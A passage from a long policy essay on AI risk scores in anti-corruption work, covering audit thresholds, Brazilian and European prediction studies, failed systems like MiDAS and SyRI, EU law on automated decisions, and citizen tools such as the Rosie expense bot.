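A needless audit takes some staff time and annoys a supplier, while a missed case might leave the public without a road. If missing a case is 9 times as bad as a needless audit, the office should audit any contract with a probability of corruption above 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. A wrongful criminal charge can ruin someone's life, but a prosecutor who holds back can often still bring the charge later if better evidence appears. If a wrongful charge is 19 times as bad as holding back when a charge is justified, a charge needs a probability of guilt above 19 / (19 + 1), or 95%.

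The table applies these invented costs to the 10,000 contracts.

| Policy | False positives | Missed cases | Total cost of mistakes if the action is an audit | Total cost of mistakes if the action is a charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on no flags | 0 | 200 | 1,800 | 200 |
| Strict threshold | 49 | 100 | 949 | 1,031 |
| Loose threshold | 490 | 40 | 850 | 9,350 |

For audits, the loose threshold does the least harm of the three. For charges, even the strict threshold does about five times as much harm as never charging anyone on the basis of a score alone. The same model can therefore be good enough to choose whom to audit but much too weak to choose whom to charge. This gives the OECD's phrase "sensitive decisions" a more definite meaning, namely decisions in which a false positive does much more harm than a missed case.

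The calculation also shows how much evidence a human investigator has to add. On the loose list, the odds that a flagged contract is corrupt are 160 to 490, or about 1 to 3. To reach a probability of 95%, or odds of 19 to 1, the investigator needs new evidence that is about 58 times as likely to turn up if the contract is corrupt as if it is honest. A payment from the winning bidder to the official's brother might be that strong. The single bid and the high price add nothing, because the score already includes them. A reviewer who just rereads the red flags and agrees with them therefore doesn't strengthen the case. Whether reviewers do more than this in practice is a separate question.

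The rule assumes that a score of 10% means a 10% chance of corruption, which is often false when the labels come from past enforcement. If inspectors catch one corrupt contract in three, a model that accurately predicts their findings will give a score of 4% to contracts that have a 12% chance of being corrupt. These contracts are above the rule's 10% threshold but would not get an audit. The office may also have more contracts above 10% than its auditors can check, in which case it has to start with the highest scores and work down as far as staffing allows.

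People find it harder to agree on how harmful each kind of error is than on the probabilities. A false positive mostly harms the wrongly accused supplier, but the agency that wants more convictions chooses the threshold. Someone who thinks punishing the innocent is wrong in itself may also refuse to accept one more wrongful charge, however many missed cases it would prevent. They could still accept the rule for audits, because a mistaken audit punishes nobody.

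Gallego and colleagues also suggest matching the response to the prediction, so that auditors might visit when a model predicts corruption, while an alert to the contracting agency may be enough when the model predicts an extension. They add that governments have to decide whether they would rather miss fewer cases or chase fewer false ones, since that choice can't be left to a model.

### Prediction studies in Brazil, Italy and Spain

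Ash and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that a risk score could improve audits, and they studied corruption itself. They collected the annual budgets of Brazilian municipalities from 2001 to 2012, with 797 categories of spending, revenue, assets and liabilities. Using random audits of 1,481 municipalities, they labelled a municipality corrupt if auditors had found severe irregularities such as illegal procurement, fraud, favouritism or over-invoicing. At their first audit, 42% were corrupt. A broader definition that included mismanagement would have covered 76%, which the researchers considered too many to be useful.

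The researchers divided the audited municipalities into five groups, trained a gradient-boosting model on four and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until every group had been tested. The model classified 72% of cases correctly, compared with 58% for always guessing "not corrupt", and had an AUC of 0.78. Simpler linear models did little or no better than guessing, so the signs of corruption seem to lie in unusual combinations of budget items. The most useful items included spending on agriculture and transport, property taxes and civil servants' travel allowances.

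The researchers then simulated auditing the municipalities with the highest scores instead of choosing them by lottery. Brazil's lottery had selected about 203 municipalities a year, and 47% of the audits found corruption. The researchers estimate that 86% would have found it if the government had audited the 203 highest-scoring municipalities. Targeting could also have found as many corrupt municipalities as the lottery did with 45% fewer audits. The final version of the study, *A Machine Learning Approach to Analyze and Support Anticorruption Policy* (2025), keeps the main conclusion that targeting could detect almost twice as many corrupt municipalities.

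Even so, a corrupt municipality's chance of an audit in a given year rises only from 3.7% to 6.7% in the simulation. Better targeting helps a small audit office choose which municipalities to audit, but it doesn't increase the number of audits the office can carry out.

Using the scores would also have affected political parties unequally, with mayors from some of Brazil's five largest parties facing many more audits than under the lottery. Ash and colleagues therefore tested a version that audits each party's municipalities at the same rate, and 84% of its audits would still have found corruption. Equal rates can reassure parties that the government is not using the software against them, with little loss in detection. But if one party really is more corrupt, equal rates protect it a little. Officials have to choose between the two policies openly, because the list of municipalities to audit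 will look plausible under either one.

Results from Europe are less direct. In Italy, de Blasio and colleagues used crime data from almost all municipalities to predict where white-collar crime would rise. U4 reports that they correctly identified over 70% of the municipalities where it did. Their measure combined corruption with other offences such as fraud, and people may report such crimes more readily in some towns than others.

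López-Iturriaga and Pastor Sanz predicted corruption in Spanish provinces from economic and political conditions. Their data on corruption came from the newspaper *El Mundo*, which had collected cases from 2000 to 2012 that had reached the courts or the press. According to U4, the model could forecast corruption in some provinces up to three years ahead, and the warning signs included property taxation and long rule by one party. Such forecasts might help a government decide where to strengthen its controls, but they are nearly useless for judging a particular official, since a province with a high score may have thousands of honest officials.

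### Whether better predictions reduce corruption

All these studies measure how well a model predicts corruption, but a government wants to reduce it, and better predictions may not do that. An accurate list has no effect if nobody reads it, if courts never punish anyone on it, or if officials steal in ways the model cannot detect.

There is good evidence that audits reduce corruption. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* used Brazil's audit lottery to compare municipalities and found that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8% and made later legal action 20% more likely. The researchers attribute most of the reduction to officials' fear of consequences other than losing an election. This supports the case for keeping people involved, because investigators and courts have to make the threat credible.

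Ash and colleagues studied the same question using the level of corruption predicted by their model. Predicted corruption fell by about half on average after audits that found corruption, but did not change after audits that found none. If this pattern is right, sending auditors to places where they are likely to find something should reduce corruption more than sending them at random. But the researchers acknowledge that officials may have switched to forms of corruption that the model does not detect, so a fall in predicted corruption is weaker evidence than a fall in what auditors find.

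Targeting might also weaken deterrence in places with low scores. Under a lottery, every eligible mayor has some chance of an audit. If the government audits only the 203 highest scores, a mayor who knows how to keep his budget looking normal can feel safe. The government could keep part of the lottery to prevent this. With 163 targeted audits and 40 random ones, it would find roughly 158 corrupt municipalities a year at the rates in the simulation, compared with 174 if it targeted every audit and 95 if it targeted none. The random audits would also keep supplying labels that do not depend on earlier scores. These benefits seem worth the loss of about 16 detections a year.

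Bidders, like mayors, can adapt to monitoring. *Corruption red flags in public procurement* compares 12 red flags available to Italy's Anticorruption Authority with 20 others that the researchers obtained partly by having people and software read the calls for tenders. Bidders know that nobody systematically monitors some of the additional flags, so they have less reason to disguise them. They will probably have more reason to do so once an agency starts using those flags. Gallego and colleagues recommend updating models regularly because of this kind of adaptation.

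The evidence from tools in use is mostly counts of activity, such as tenders suspended. Brazil's Alice system, which emails auditors about risky tenders, helped to suspend or cancel tenders worth more than R$9.7 billion (about US$1.75 billion) between 2019 and 2022, according to U4. That is a much larger practical result than any of the simulations has shown. But auditors can suspend a tender because of a harmless drafting error, and they might have caught some of the corrupt tenders without Alice. To estimate how much corruption Alice prevented, researchers would need to compare similar tenders with and without its alerts.

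Peru's Inspector AI, which screens reports of suspicious financial transactions, has a similar limitation. U4 reports that the country's financial intelligence unit more than doubled the number of transactions it passed to prosecutors after it started using the software. The unit receives about 23,000 suspicious cases a year, so faster reading is valuable. But the referral figure concerns money laundering, only some of which involves corruption, and more referrals could mean better detection or just more work for prosecutors.

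A government can deploy a risk score and get nothing from it, as happened with SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud. SyRI combined records on work, taxes, housing, debts and benefits to select people for investigation. In its first five years, only two of the five projects municipalities requested went ahead. According to U4, the newspaper *de Volkskrant* found that none of SyRI's investigations had uncovered new fraud. A court stopped the system in 2020 on privacy grounds. SyRI is an imperfect comparison for anti-corruption tools because welfare claimants have far less power than officials, but its lack of results matters for tools that rely on the same kind of data.

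### Language models and document review

Anti-corruption bodies have so far used large language models, the systems behind chatbots, for more modest work than scoring contracts. The OECD surveyed 59 organisations in 39 countries, including auditors and anti-corruption agencies. According to U4's summary, they saw the most value in using the models to gather evidence and review documents, but few had advanced projects. Their biggest concern was a shortage of skills, ahead of data privacy and money. The OECD advises agencies to start with low-risk tasks, where mistakes do less harm, before moving to more analytical ones.

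Transparency International UK, a civil society group, used such models to sort through several hundred thousand news articles about corruption in health care. The software picked out the relevant ones, classified the type of corruption and extracted places and dates, leaving about 26,000 articles that people can search. If the model occasionally labels a bribery case as embezzlement, a researcher can correct it without much harm. U4 considers routine work of this kind the most common and immediately valuable use of AI in the field.

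Document review becomes riskier as it gets closer to a prosecution. A language model can invent a payment, but an investigator who checks the original document will discover the error. She is much less likely to notice a document that the software left out. Britain's Serious Fraud Office had this problem with its older, more conventional document software. In February 2025, it noticed that formatting problems were causing searches to miss documents. The office has also been reviewing whether software used in dozens of earlier cases handled punctuation correctly, and defence lawyers have asked whether prosecutors in those cases disclosed all the evidence they should have. People made every decision to bring charges, but they may have made some without seeing the whole file.

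## The case for keeping accusation and punishment with people

The calculation in the previous section rules out automatic charges because risk scores are too often wrong, so that objection would disappear if the scores became accurate enough. A stricter position would keep accusation and punishment with people even if software made fewer mistakes than prosecutors and judges. People who hold it can accept software that ranks contracts, links company registers or sorts documents, but they object when the state accuses or punishes someone without an official deciding to do so.

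Two arguments support this limit, one about what officials owe their colleagues and the other about what the state owes the person it accuses.

### What officials owe one another

In *Political Corruption*, the philosophers Ceva and Ferretti (2021) treat corruption as a failure inside an institution, whether or not it breaks a law. A public body works only if its members use their powers for the purposes of their posts. A road engineer cannot do her job properly if the colleague who runs the tenders favours his cousin. Members therefore owe one another an honest account of how they use their powers, which Ceva and Ferretti call "office accountability". On this view, officials are corrupt when they pursue an aim they could not justify to their colleagues as part of the job.

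In one example from this literature, an officer at a job centre has to contact candidates for an interpreter's job. She picks an acquaintance who owes her money, so that he can earn enough to repay her. He is qualified, nobody pays a bribe, and she may not have broken any rule, so a model that looks for rule-breaking may find nothing. A supervisor who asks her to explain the choice might still find that she has no good reason for it.

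The argument against automating this kind of scrutiny has five steps:

1. Officials owe one another reasons for how they use their powers.
2. Fighting corruption includes asking for those reasons and acting when they are bad.
3. Officials can do this only if they understand the grounds for decisions in their own institution.
4. When a model does the scrutinising, officials understand fewer of those grounds and ask fewer questions.
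5. Officials should therefore keep the main responsibility for investigating one another, and use models only to help them.

Officials may fail to understand a model because it is technically hard to interpret, because the vendor treats the code as a trade secret, or because nobody has taught them what a risk score means. Governments can reduce these problems by choosing simpler models, demanding access to the code and training their staff. Explanation software can show which features raised a score, but not that a clerk entered the wrong income or that the rule itself is unfair, so it is less of a remedy than it seems.

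The loss of engagement is harder to repair. An official who expects the software to flag irregular tenders may stop asking about them, and one who thinks the government installed it out of distrust for her may care less about the integrity of her office. *The coming war on the hidden algorithms that trap people in poverty* (Hao, 2020) describes American officials who, when questioned in court about flawed benefits decisions, said the computer had made them.

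How often officials disengage is an empirical question, and an accurate model that everyone understood might do little damage of this kind. Only the first step of the argument would still be a reason to keep these decisions with people if the model were perfectly accurate. A colleague who asks for an explanation has to accept or reject it, and others can later ask her why, whereas a low risk score doesn't require anyone to take a position they could be asked to defend.

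### Officials who already shield each other

In a corruption trap, officials do not provide this accountability anyway. If the director, engineers and auditors of a roads department share the kickbacks, a clerk who asks about a tender may lose her job. The members of such a ring hold one another accountable for keeping quiet, so the department would lose nothing valuable if a model took over the scrutiny.

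This reply rules out leaving scrutiny to those particular officials. It doesn't show that software should bring the charges, because people outside the department can do that, as Albania's special prosecutors did. A model may also make it easier for colleagues to question each other. A clerk who would never dare challenge her director about a single bid can tell him that the system has flagged the contract and that the form requires a reason. This works only if the director can't delete the flag and someone outside the department reads his answer.

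The choice is much harder in a country with no honest prosecutors, where the alternative to automatic accusation may be no accusation at all. Office accountability alone is a weak defense of the limit there. The second argument does not depend on whether officials are honest with one another.

### What the state owes the accused

Suppose a model flags 100 officials, of whom 98 have taken bribes. If one of them asks what she has done and the model's score is the only evidence, the prosecutor can reply only that 98% of officials with her combination of features are corrupt. She cannot rebut that with an alibi or a witness. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives anyone facing a criminal charge the right to know the nature and cause of the accusation and to question the witnesses against them, and a score gives the defence very little to question. Legal philosophers use the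 term "proof paradox" for similar cases, in which many people are unwilling to convict on statistics alone, even when the statistics are more reliable than the eyewitnesses whom courts accept.

A defender of automation can point out that courts convict people on DNA evidence, which is statistical, as risk scores are. The usual answer is that a crime can leave the culprit's DNA behind, whereas a tender can have a single bidder and a high price without any crime. A payment from the winning bidder to an official's brother is more like DNA, because it is a trace of a particular event. The official can dispute it, perhaps by proving that her brother sold the bidder a car. This distinction is a strong reason not to charge people on risk scores, but it doesn't rule out letting a machine charge them on bank records, since software can find payments too.

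The case for keeping accusation and punishment with people rests partly on responsibility. An official can lose her job and reputation over a criminal charge long before any court considers her guilt. Supporters of the limit therefore think a person should have to take responsibility for the charge, listen to the official's answer, drop the charge if the answer is good, and explain the decision if there were never good grounds for it. But if software would accuse fewer innocent people than prosecutors do, keeping prosecutors in charge means that more innocent people will face charges. Someone who judges institutions only by their results will then reject the limit, and its supporters have to accept that harm rather than assume that people make fewer mistakes.

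### Five steps from inquiry to sentence

Prosecution consists of several decisions, and the two arguments apply to some more than others. Procedures vary by country, but the table shows the usual pattern.

| Step | What the decision-maker must be able to explain | Where the accused can object | Work that software could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening an inquiry | Why this case deserves attention ahead of others | Often nowhere until later, because she does not know about it | Rank cases and list red flags |
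| Gathering evidence | Why a search or a request for bank records is necessary and proportionate | A judge, though often only after the search | Sort documents and link records |
| Charging | Which act broke which law, and what evidence supports each part of the offence | The prosecutor, then a court | Assemble the file and point out gaps |
| Judging guilt | Which evidence the court believes, and why the defence's account fails | An appeal court | Find passages and earlier judgments |
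| Sentencing | Why this person deserves this penalty | An appeal court | Show sentences in similar cases |

Software already has the most influence at the first step, where a mistake does the least harm. But suspects are also least able to object at that step. If investigators pursue only opposition mayors, for example, no mayor can prove it from her own file. An outside auditor would have to compare the cases the system flagged with the ones investigators pursued.

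Some agencies let people answer early. Qerimi's *Identifying and Outlining the Governing Principles on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes how Armenia's Corruption Prevention Commission screens officials' asset declarations. Its software looks for discrepancies, and the commission is testing an AI component that learns from the results of earlier checks. The system only sets priorities, and officials whose declarations it flags receive notice and a chance to respond. The commission explains the general logic but keeps the full algorithm secret, partly to protect personal data. This secrecy matters less if the notice specifies the discrepancy, because an official can explain why a flat is missing from her declaration without knowing how many points the omission added to her score.

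Charging requires more judgment. In a bribery case, the prosecutor usually has to show that the official received something and that it was connected to the official's work. The prosecutor may also decide to spare a clerk who took US$20 and will testify against the minister who took millions. Software that charged everyone with strong enough evidence against them would lose that witness. But a corrupt prosecutor can use the same discretion to protect the minister. Keeping the decision with a person therefore makes sense only if that person has to record their reasons and someone independent can review them.

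### Systems that prosecutors and courts use

The best-known prosecution system comes from Shanghai. Stephen Chen, who also reported on Zero Trust, wrote in the *South China Morning Post* in December 2021 that researchers had built an "AI prosecutor" and tested it with the Pudong district's prosecution office. They had trained it on more than 17,000 cases and claimed that it could choose a charge from a written description of a case with 97% accuracy. It covered eight common offences, but not bribery. They included theft, credit card fraud and "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", a charge the Chinese authorities often use against critics of the government. If the researchers measured accuracy against the charges prosecutors had brought, reproducing a politically motivated charge would have counted as a correct answer.

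China's Supreme People's Court adopted something close to the principled limit in a December 2022 opinion. It told courts that AI must not replace judges in deciding cases, however far the technology advances, and that judges may use its results only for reference. The rule may not hold in practice, because judges who have to justify every departure from the software's suggestions may follow them by default.

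When deciding sentences, judges in several American states also consult COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled in *State v. Loomis* (2016) that a judge may consider the score but must not let it determine the sentence. The defendant had complained that he could not check how the tool weighed his answers, because the company treated this as a trade secret. The case concerned a drive-by shooting, not corruption, but an official scored by a secret method would have the same complaint.

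Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS both to detect benefit fraud and to rule on it. Officers had previously interviewed claimants and used their discretion, but MiDAS treated any discrepancy between a claimant's information and other records as fraud. It wrongly accused more than 34,000 people, some of whom lost their homes or went bankrupt. Around 90% of its fraud findings were wrong, according to Calo and Citron's *The Automated Administrative State* (2021).

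MiDAS shows what happens when nobody can explain an accusation. Many claimants said they never received proper notice of the allegations against them, and agency staff could not produce evidence for those allegations at hearings. The legislature eventually required the agency to make fraud findings manually. Because MiDAS was so inaccurate, it does not show whether automatic punishment would be acceptable if it worked. As with SyRI, welfare claimants are an imperfect comparison for officials, but a small contractor or junior clerk accused of corruption might be in much the same position.

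### When a score counts as a decision in EU law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises them with suitable safeguards. An anti-corruption agency would normally need such a law. Recital 71, which explains the article, mentions fraud and tax-evasion monitoring as purposes for which a law may authorise these decisions. People should still be able to obtain human intervention, an explanation and a chance to challenge the result.

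The word "solely" seemed to leave a large loophole, since an agency could have someone sign whatever the software produced. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call the SCHUFA judgment, made this harder. A lender had turned down a woman after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German company that scores consumers' creditworthiness. SCHUFA told her the score but refused to disclose how it had weighed her data, arguing that its business partners made the actual decisions. The referring German court saw a gap in this arrangement, because SCHUFA had no duty to reveal the information and the lender did not have it.

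The judges in Luxembourg agreed that there was a gap. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes them as saying that a poor score led to a refusal "in almost all cases", and that treating the score as mere preparation would risk circumventing Article 22. They held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract with the person scored. According to the law firm Michalsons, the case then went back to the German court, which had to decide whether national law authorised the scoring.

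The judgment concerned consumer credit, but its reasoning also applies to some procurement tools. Suppose an agency sends the roads department a risk score for a self-employed surveyor, and the department rejects nearly everyone whose score is above 70. The score would probably count as a decision even though an official signs each rejection. A score that only moved the surveyor up an auditor's list probably would not, since an audit rarely has such serious effects by itself.

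Two gaps limit this protection. The GDPR protects human beings, so a construction company cannot invoke Article 22 when a model marks its bid as suspicious. The GDPR also does not cover police and prosecutors when they process data to investigate crimes. A separate EU directive does, and it prohibits purely automated decisions that harm a person unless a law authorises such decisions and gives the person at least a right to human intervention. A parliament could therefore, in principle, authorise an automatic accusation as long as the accused could demand that a person review it.

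The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups that opposes the change, says in *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) that the proposal would have moved the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions, and that member states dropped this from a draft compromise text.

### The AI Act and procurement scores

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. The ban does not cover software that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts. A tool like Brazil's Mara, whose inputs include civil servants' education and political affiliations, could well be illegal in the EU if investigators used it to decide whom to suspect. Aarvik (2019) wrote in a report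 for U4 that even Brazilian law did not allow investigations based on Mara's scores.

The Act also lists high-risk uses, which remain legal but carry duties on data quality, documentation and human oversight. For law enforcement, the list includes tools that evaluate the reliability of evidence, assess a person's risk of offending using more than profiling alone, or profile people during an investigation. It also covers tools that help judges research and interpret facts and law. A recital to the Act, which guides its interpretation, adds that the final decision in court must remain with a human.

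These duties do not apply yet. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that negotiators agreed on a new timeline in May 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to listed uses such as law enforcement, and the later one to AI in regulated products such as machinery.

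Whether a procurement score falls under these rules depends on whom it scores and who uses it. The Act's wording is narrower than Qerimi's reading, which treats fraud detection in general as high-risk. The law enforcement entries concern authorities that deal with crime and mostly cover tools that assess people. They often won't apply to a procurement agency that scores contracts for possible audits, but they may apply to an anti-corruption prosecutor who uses similar software to profile the winning company's owners. The recitals also exclude risk analysis of companies' suspicious transactions from the ban on crime prediction. Agencies can therefore use much of the software described in the previous section without meeting the Act's high-risk duties. Qerimi still recommends that they use it only to set priorities, have people validate the results and let bidders challenge them.

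The oversight duty requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) argues that an overseer needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, enough self-control not to simply defer to the machine, and fitting intentions. Good design can help with the first three, but it cannot give a bribed prosecutor better intentions, so the Act's main safeguard is weakest in a corruption trap.

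### International agreements

In December 2025, the 192 parties to the UN Convention against Corruption adopted a declaration on AI by consensus at a meeting in Qatar. According to the UN Information Service's *COSP11, DOHA, 2025* (2025), the declaration calls on states to use AI to strengthen cross-border law enforcement and to measure corruption risks more accurately and objectively.

The states said much less about the limits of AI. UNCAC Coalition's *Analysis of CoSP11 Adopted Resolutions* (2026), by a network of civil society groups, notes that human oversight appears in the preamble but in none of the paragraphs on what states should do. The text also doesn't commit states to making public bodies' algorithms transparent. Earlier drafts called for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI throughout, but the final version mentions this only by citing an older UN resolution. The parties did ask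 the UN's crime office to collect examples of anti-corruption AI, including failures. This could be useful because agencies rarely publicise their failures. Such resolutions are not legally binding in any case.

A separate Doha conference that year, on AI and human rights, went further. Its final declaration encouraged states to ensure human decision-making in justice and law enforcement, according to Qatar News Agency's *International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights Concludes with Doha Declaration*. That is much closer to the principled limit, but the states parties to the anti-corruption convention did not adopt the declaration.

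Qerimi explains that the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI binds the countries that join it to oversee AI systems and give people effective remedies, but lets them adjust the form and depth of oversight to the risk. A government could therefore argue that a right of appeal is enough and that no person needs to approve each accusation beforehand.

### Who is liable for a wrong accusation

Software cannot pay damages or go to prison. If a system wrongly accuses the winning bidder for a road contract, the bidder might sue the agency that used it, the company that built it or the official who signed the accusation. In the Diella case, Albania's Constitutional Court took the view that the official who legally holds a power remains responsible for it. But *AI and Corruption* (AllahRakha, 2025) finds that many countries have no clear rules on who is responsible when AI contributes to corruption,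 and that many public systems have no external checks.

The Michigan claimants' experience shows that a remedy can take years even when the errors are obvious. They sued the state and the companies behind MiDAS, and defendants resisted disclosing how the system worked, sometimes by citing intellectual property. A judge ruled in 2021 that the companies could face claims. Michigan's Supreme Court allowed claims for damages against the state in 2022, and the state later agreed to pay US$20 million, about seven years after the last automated accusation.

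EU law would only partly help a wrongly accused contractor. The GDPR provides compensation when someone breaks its rules, but an agency can follow them all and still produce a false positive. New product liability rules cover software from December 2026, but they deal with harm such as injury, damaged property and lost data, not a lost contract or a ruined reputation. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. The contractor would mostly have to rely on national rules about when the state must pay for its mistakes.

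Keeping a person in charge does not guarantee compensation either. American prosecutors, for example, have absolute immunity from civil claims over their decisions to bring charges. A human decision-maker is still useful to the accused, because a court can ask her for reasons and a superior can discipline her. But an official who has two minutes to approve each file cannot give reasons or offer the accused much protection, and the agency may blame her when something goes wrong.

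A government could instead make the agency compensate everyone it wrongly accuses, even if no one was careless, and let it recover the money from the vendor if the code was at fault. The agency would then bear some of the harm from its false positives, which it can otherwise ignore when it sets the threshold. This incentive is weaker when officials pay with public money, and in a corruption trap the courts that award the damages may not be independent.

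## The case for putting the tools in citizens' hands

The three positions so far differ on how much authority a tool should have, but all of them mainly concern tools run by governments. Köbis and colleagues argue that the success of anti-corruption AI depends strongly on who runs it. They say governments can use it to entrench their power, which creates new risks of corruption, while citizens, journalists and civil society groups can use it to keep officials in check. On this fourth position, a highly autonomous tool run by a newspaper may be less worrying than a tool with less autonomy run by a ministry.

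### Power over data and code

Köbis and colleagues start from the idea that power rests with whoever has the data and the code. A government has its own aims, such as staying in office. The researchers also cite evidence from several disciplines that concentrated power tends to lead to abuse. Requiring an official to approve each case doesn't solve this, because the official works for the same government.

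In the road contract example, suppose only the ministry can calculate the contract's risk score. If it ignores a high score, nobody outside will know. If a newspaper can calculate the same score from published tender data, the ministry can still ignore it, but has to do so in public.

A citizens' group also has fewer ways to misuse a tool, since it has no official powers to hand over to software. It can still do harm by publishing, because a false accusation is harmful whether it comes from a ministry or a volunteer.

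Köbis and colleagues accept that a citizens' project is not legitimate just because citizens run it, and they warn that programs for reporting corruption could turn into denunciation campaigns. Watchdog groups are unelected, and one with close ties to a party could choose its targets as selectively as a government. But if the data and code are open, a rival group can run the same software on the politicians left out, which it cannot do when a government keeps both secret.

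### How the two models differ

Brazil is a good place to compare the models because it has many tools of both kinds. Of the 31 AI-based anti-corruption tools operating there in 2020, government agencies had built 23, IBM had supplied one to the Federal Police, and civil society had created seven. The table shows how government and civil society tools usually differ.

| | Top-down | Bottom-up |
|---|---|---|
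| Data | Protected government records and open data | Open data, leaks and reports from the public |
| Checks on the software | Mostly internal, often with secret code | Open to outsiders if the group publishes its code |
| Checks on each case | Usually an auditor or inspector, before the agency acts | Whatever the group chooses to do before it publishes |
| Publicity | Findings mostly stay inside government | Findings go to the public, often on social media |
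| Resources | Public money and permanent staff | Donations, grants, subscriptions, advertising and volunteers |

Limited access to data is the hardest disadvantage for citizens to overcome. A tax agency can compare an official's income with protected records, while a citizens' group can analyse only what the state publishes or someone leaks. A government can therefore disable a citizens' tool by publishing less.

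Köbis and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce this dependence. Under the GDPR, people can obtain the data that digital platforms hold about them, and they could donate it to anti-corruption projects. Movement data might reveal defects in a new road, for example, which can be a sign of corruption in its construction. Governments could also record spending in a blockchain, a ledger copied across many computers, including those of ordinary citizens. An official could not secretly change an entry later, but the ledger would not show whether an entry was false to begin with.

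Government and citizen-run tools have opposite strengths in error checking. In a government agency, an auditor usually reviews a flagged case before anyone acts on it, but outsiders can rarely examine the software. The Court of Accounts of the State of Rio de Janeiro refused to give a researcher even general information about the inputs and outputs of Iris, a tool that uses street-level images to estimate whether a bidder is a ghost company. The Federal Police gave incomplete answers about three of their tools, arguing that disclosure could compromise investigations. That may be true, but without disclosure nobody outside government can find out whether the tools are biased.

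Most Brazilian citizens' groups publish their code, so any programmer can look for mistakes in it. But open code doesn't ensure that anyone checks a particular accusation before it is published. According to *Who Acts, and Who Is Watched?* (Aizupiete and Jekabsone, 2026), governments have an advantage because internal communication hides the AI's errors and protects their reputation, while bottom-up tools expose their errors to the public. Hiding an error is hardly an advantage for the person it harms. A public error is easier to discover and correct, but by then it has already harmed the person it names.

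Money affects how long a tool lasts. Aizupiete and Jekabsone found only one bottom-up AI anti-corruption tool in the European Union, a Hungarian project called Red Flags, which automatically checked procurement documents and published the high-risk cases. It has been inactive since 2023. They searched with Google and ChatGPT, so they may have missed smaller projects. A government agency can keep paying for a tool that few people notice, whereas a citizens' group has to keep finding donors and volunteers.

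### Operação Serenata de Amor, from receipt to tweet

The best-known bottom-up tool is Rosie, a bot that checks the expenses of members of Brazil's lower house of Congress. It came out of two decades of activism, described in Odilla's *From concerned citizens to civic bots*, in which Brazilians carried out citizens' audits, trained one another to use open data and pressed for more transparency. In 2013, for example, a salesperson posted a YouTube tutorial on comparing politicians' expenses with company records, then asked volunteers to visit and photograph the firms that politicians had hired. The campaign became Operação Política Supervisionada (OPS), or Operation Supervised Politics.

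Rosie's creators launched Operação Serenata de Amor (Operation Love Serenade) in 2016, a few months after the impeachment of President Dilma Rousseff. Odilla and Mattoni report in *Unveiling the layers of data activism* that 1,286 people donated R$80,424 (about US$24,700), which paid a team of eight, including the three founders, for three months. More than 600 people joined the project's group on the messaging app Telegram, and 102 contributed through GitHub, a site for sharing code. According to the founders, few of the people the project attracted were anti-corruption activists.

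The project relied on unusually detailed public data. Members of Congress can claim refunds for costs such as meals, car hire, flights and fuel. Odilla and Veloso (2024) explain in *Citizens and their bots that sniff corruption* that Congress publishes the sums and receipts, and that the tax authorities publish who owns each company that issued a receipt, where it is and whether it still operates.

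Rosie combines these records with information from Google, Foursquare and Yelp to calculate distances and average prices. An unusually high price might indicate an inflated claim, and two receipts from distant cities on the same afternoon would be hard to explain. The programmers also turned the lower house's rules into tests. Members may not claim for alcohol or for other people's meals, so a receipt that lists beer or more than one full meal is suspicious. Rosie does not cover the Senate because its spending rules are less clear.

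In three months, Rosie flagged more than 3,000 expenses. The team then worked intensively to prepare formal complaints, and reported to the lower house 629 doubtful reimbursements involving 216 of its members. One receipt was for the equivalent of 12 kg of food at a single meal.

Odilla and Veloso found that Serenata de Amor and OPS began to name politicians publicly only when the authorities did not respond to their findings as expected. Rosie automatically posted suspicious expense claims on Twitter (now X) and invited followers to investigate. Some politicians apologised publicly and promised to pay the money back. The posts also attracted journalists and new supporters, which the activists had not foreseen.

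These results are real, but it is hard to estimate from them how much corruption Rosie prevented. Members who promised to repay may not have done so, and those who learned what the bot looked for may have become more careful with receipts rather than more honest. OPS claims that its audits saved R$6.2 million (about US$1.2 million), but the figure is self-reported, and volunteers did much of the work.

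Rosie can also detect only a narrow range of misconduct. It checks published records against written rules, so it can find a beer on a restaurant bill but not a bribe in a foreign bank account. A member who helps a friend win a contract may not break any rule that software can check. The bot holds powerful people to account for fairly small sums, which may still matter if it helps voters judge whom to trust with larger ones.

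Rosie's posts received fewer likes and retweets than its creators had hoped. The founders had planned the project as a technology startup with a social purpose and, according to Odilla and Mattoni, never aimed to do advocacy. Odilla and Mattoni attribute the founders' eventual withdrawal to commercial values and the difficulty of keeping the project active and engaging. It is unclear whether Rosie was still working in 2026. The code is open source, so others could restart it, but they would need time, money and continued access to the data.

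Ukraine's Dozorro portal applies a similar idea to procurement. Köbis and colleagues say it uses AI to flag tenders with a high risk of corruption and tells the public about them. An early warning can prevent a loss, whereas Rosie checks money that members have already spent. A flagged tender also doesn't necessarily identify a culprit, although readers may draw their own conclusions about the winning firm and the officials who chose it.

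### From publicity to consequences

A public warning reduces corruption only if people respond and someone with authority then acts. Starke, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Designing algorithms against corruption*, ran a conjoint experiment on how a bot's messages could encourage collective action. It is one of the few survey experiments about an anti-corruption tool itself, although it did not examine how much authority the bot should have.

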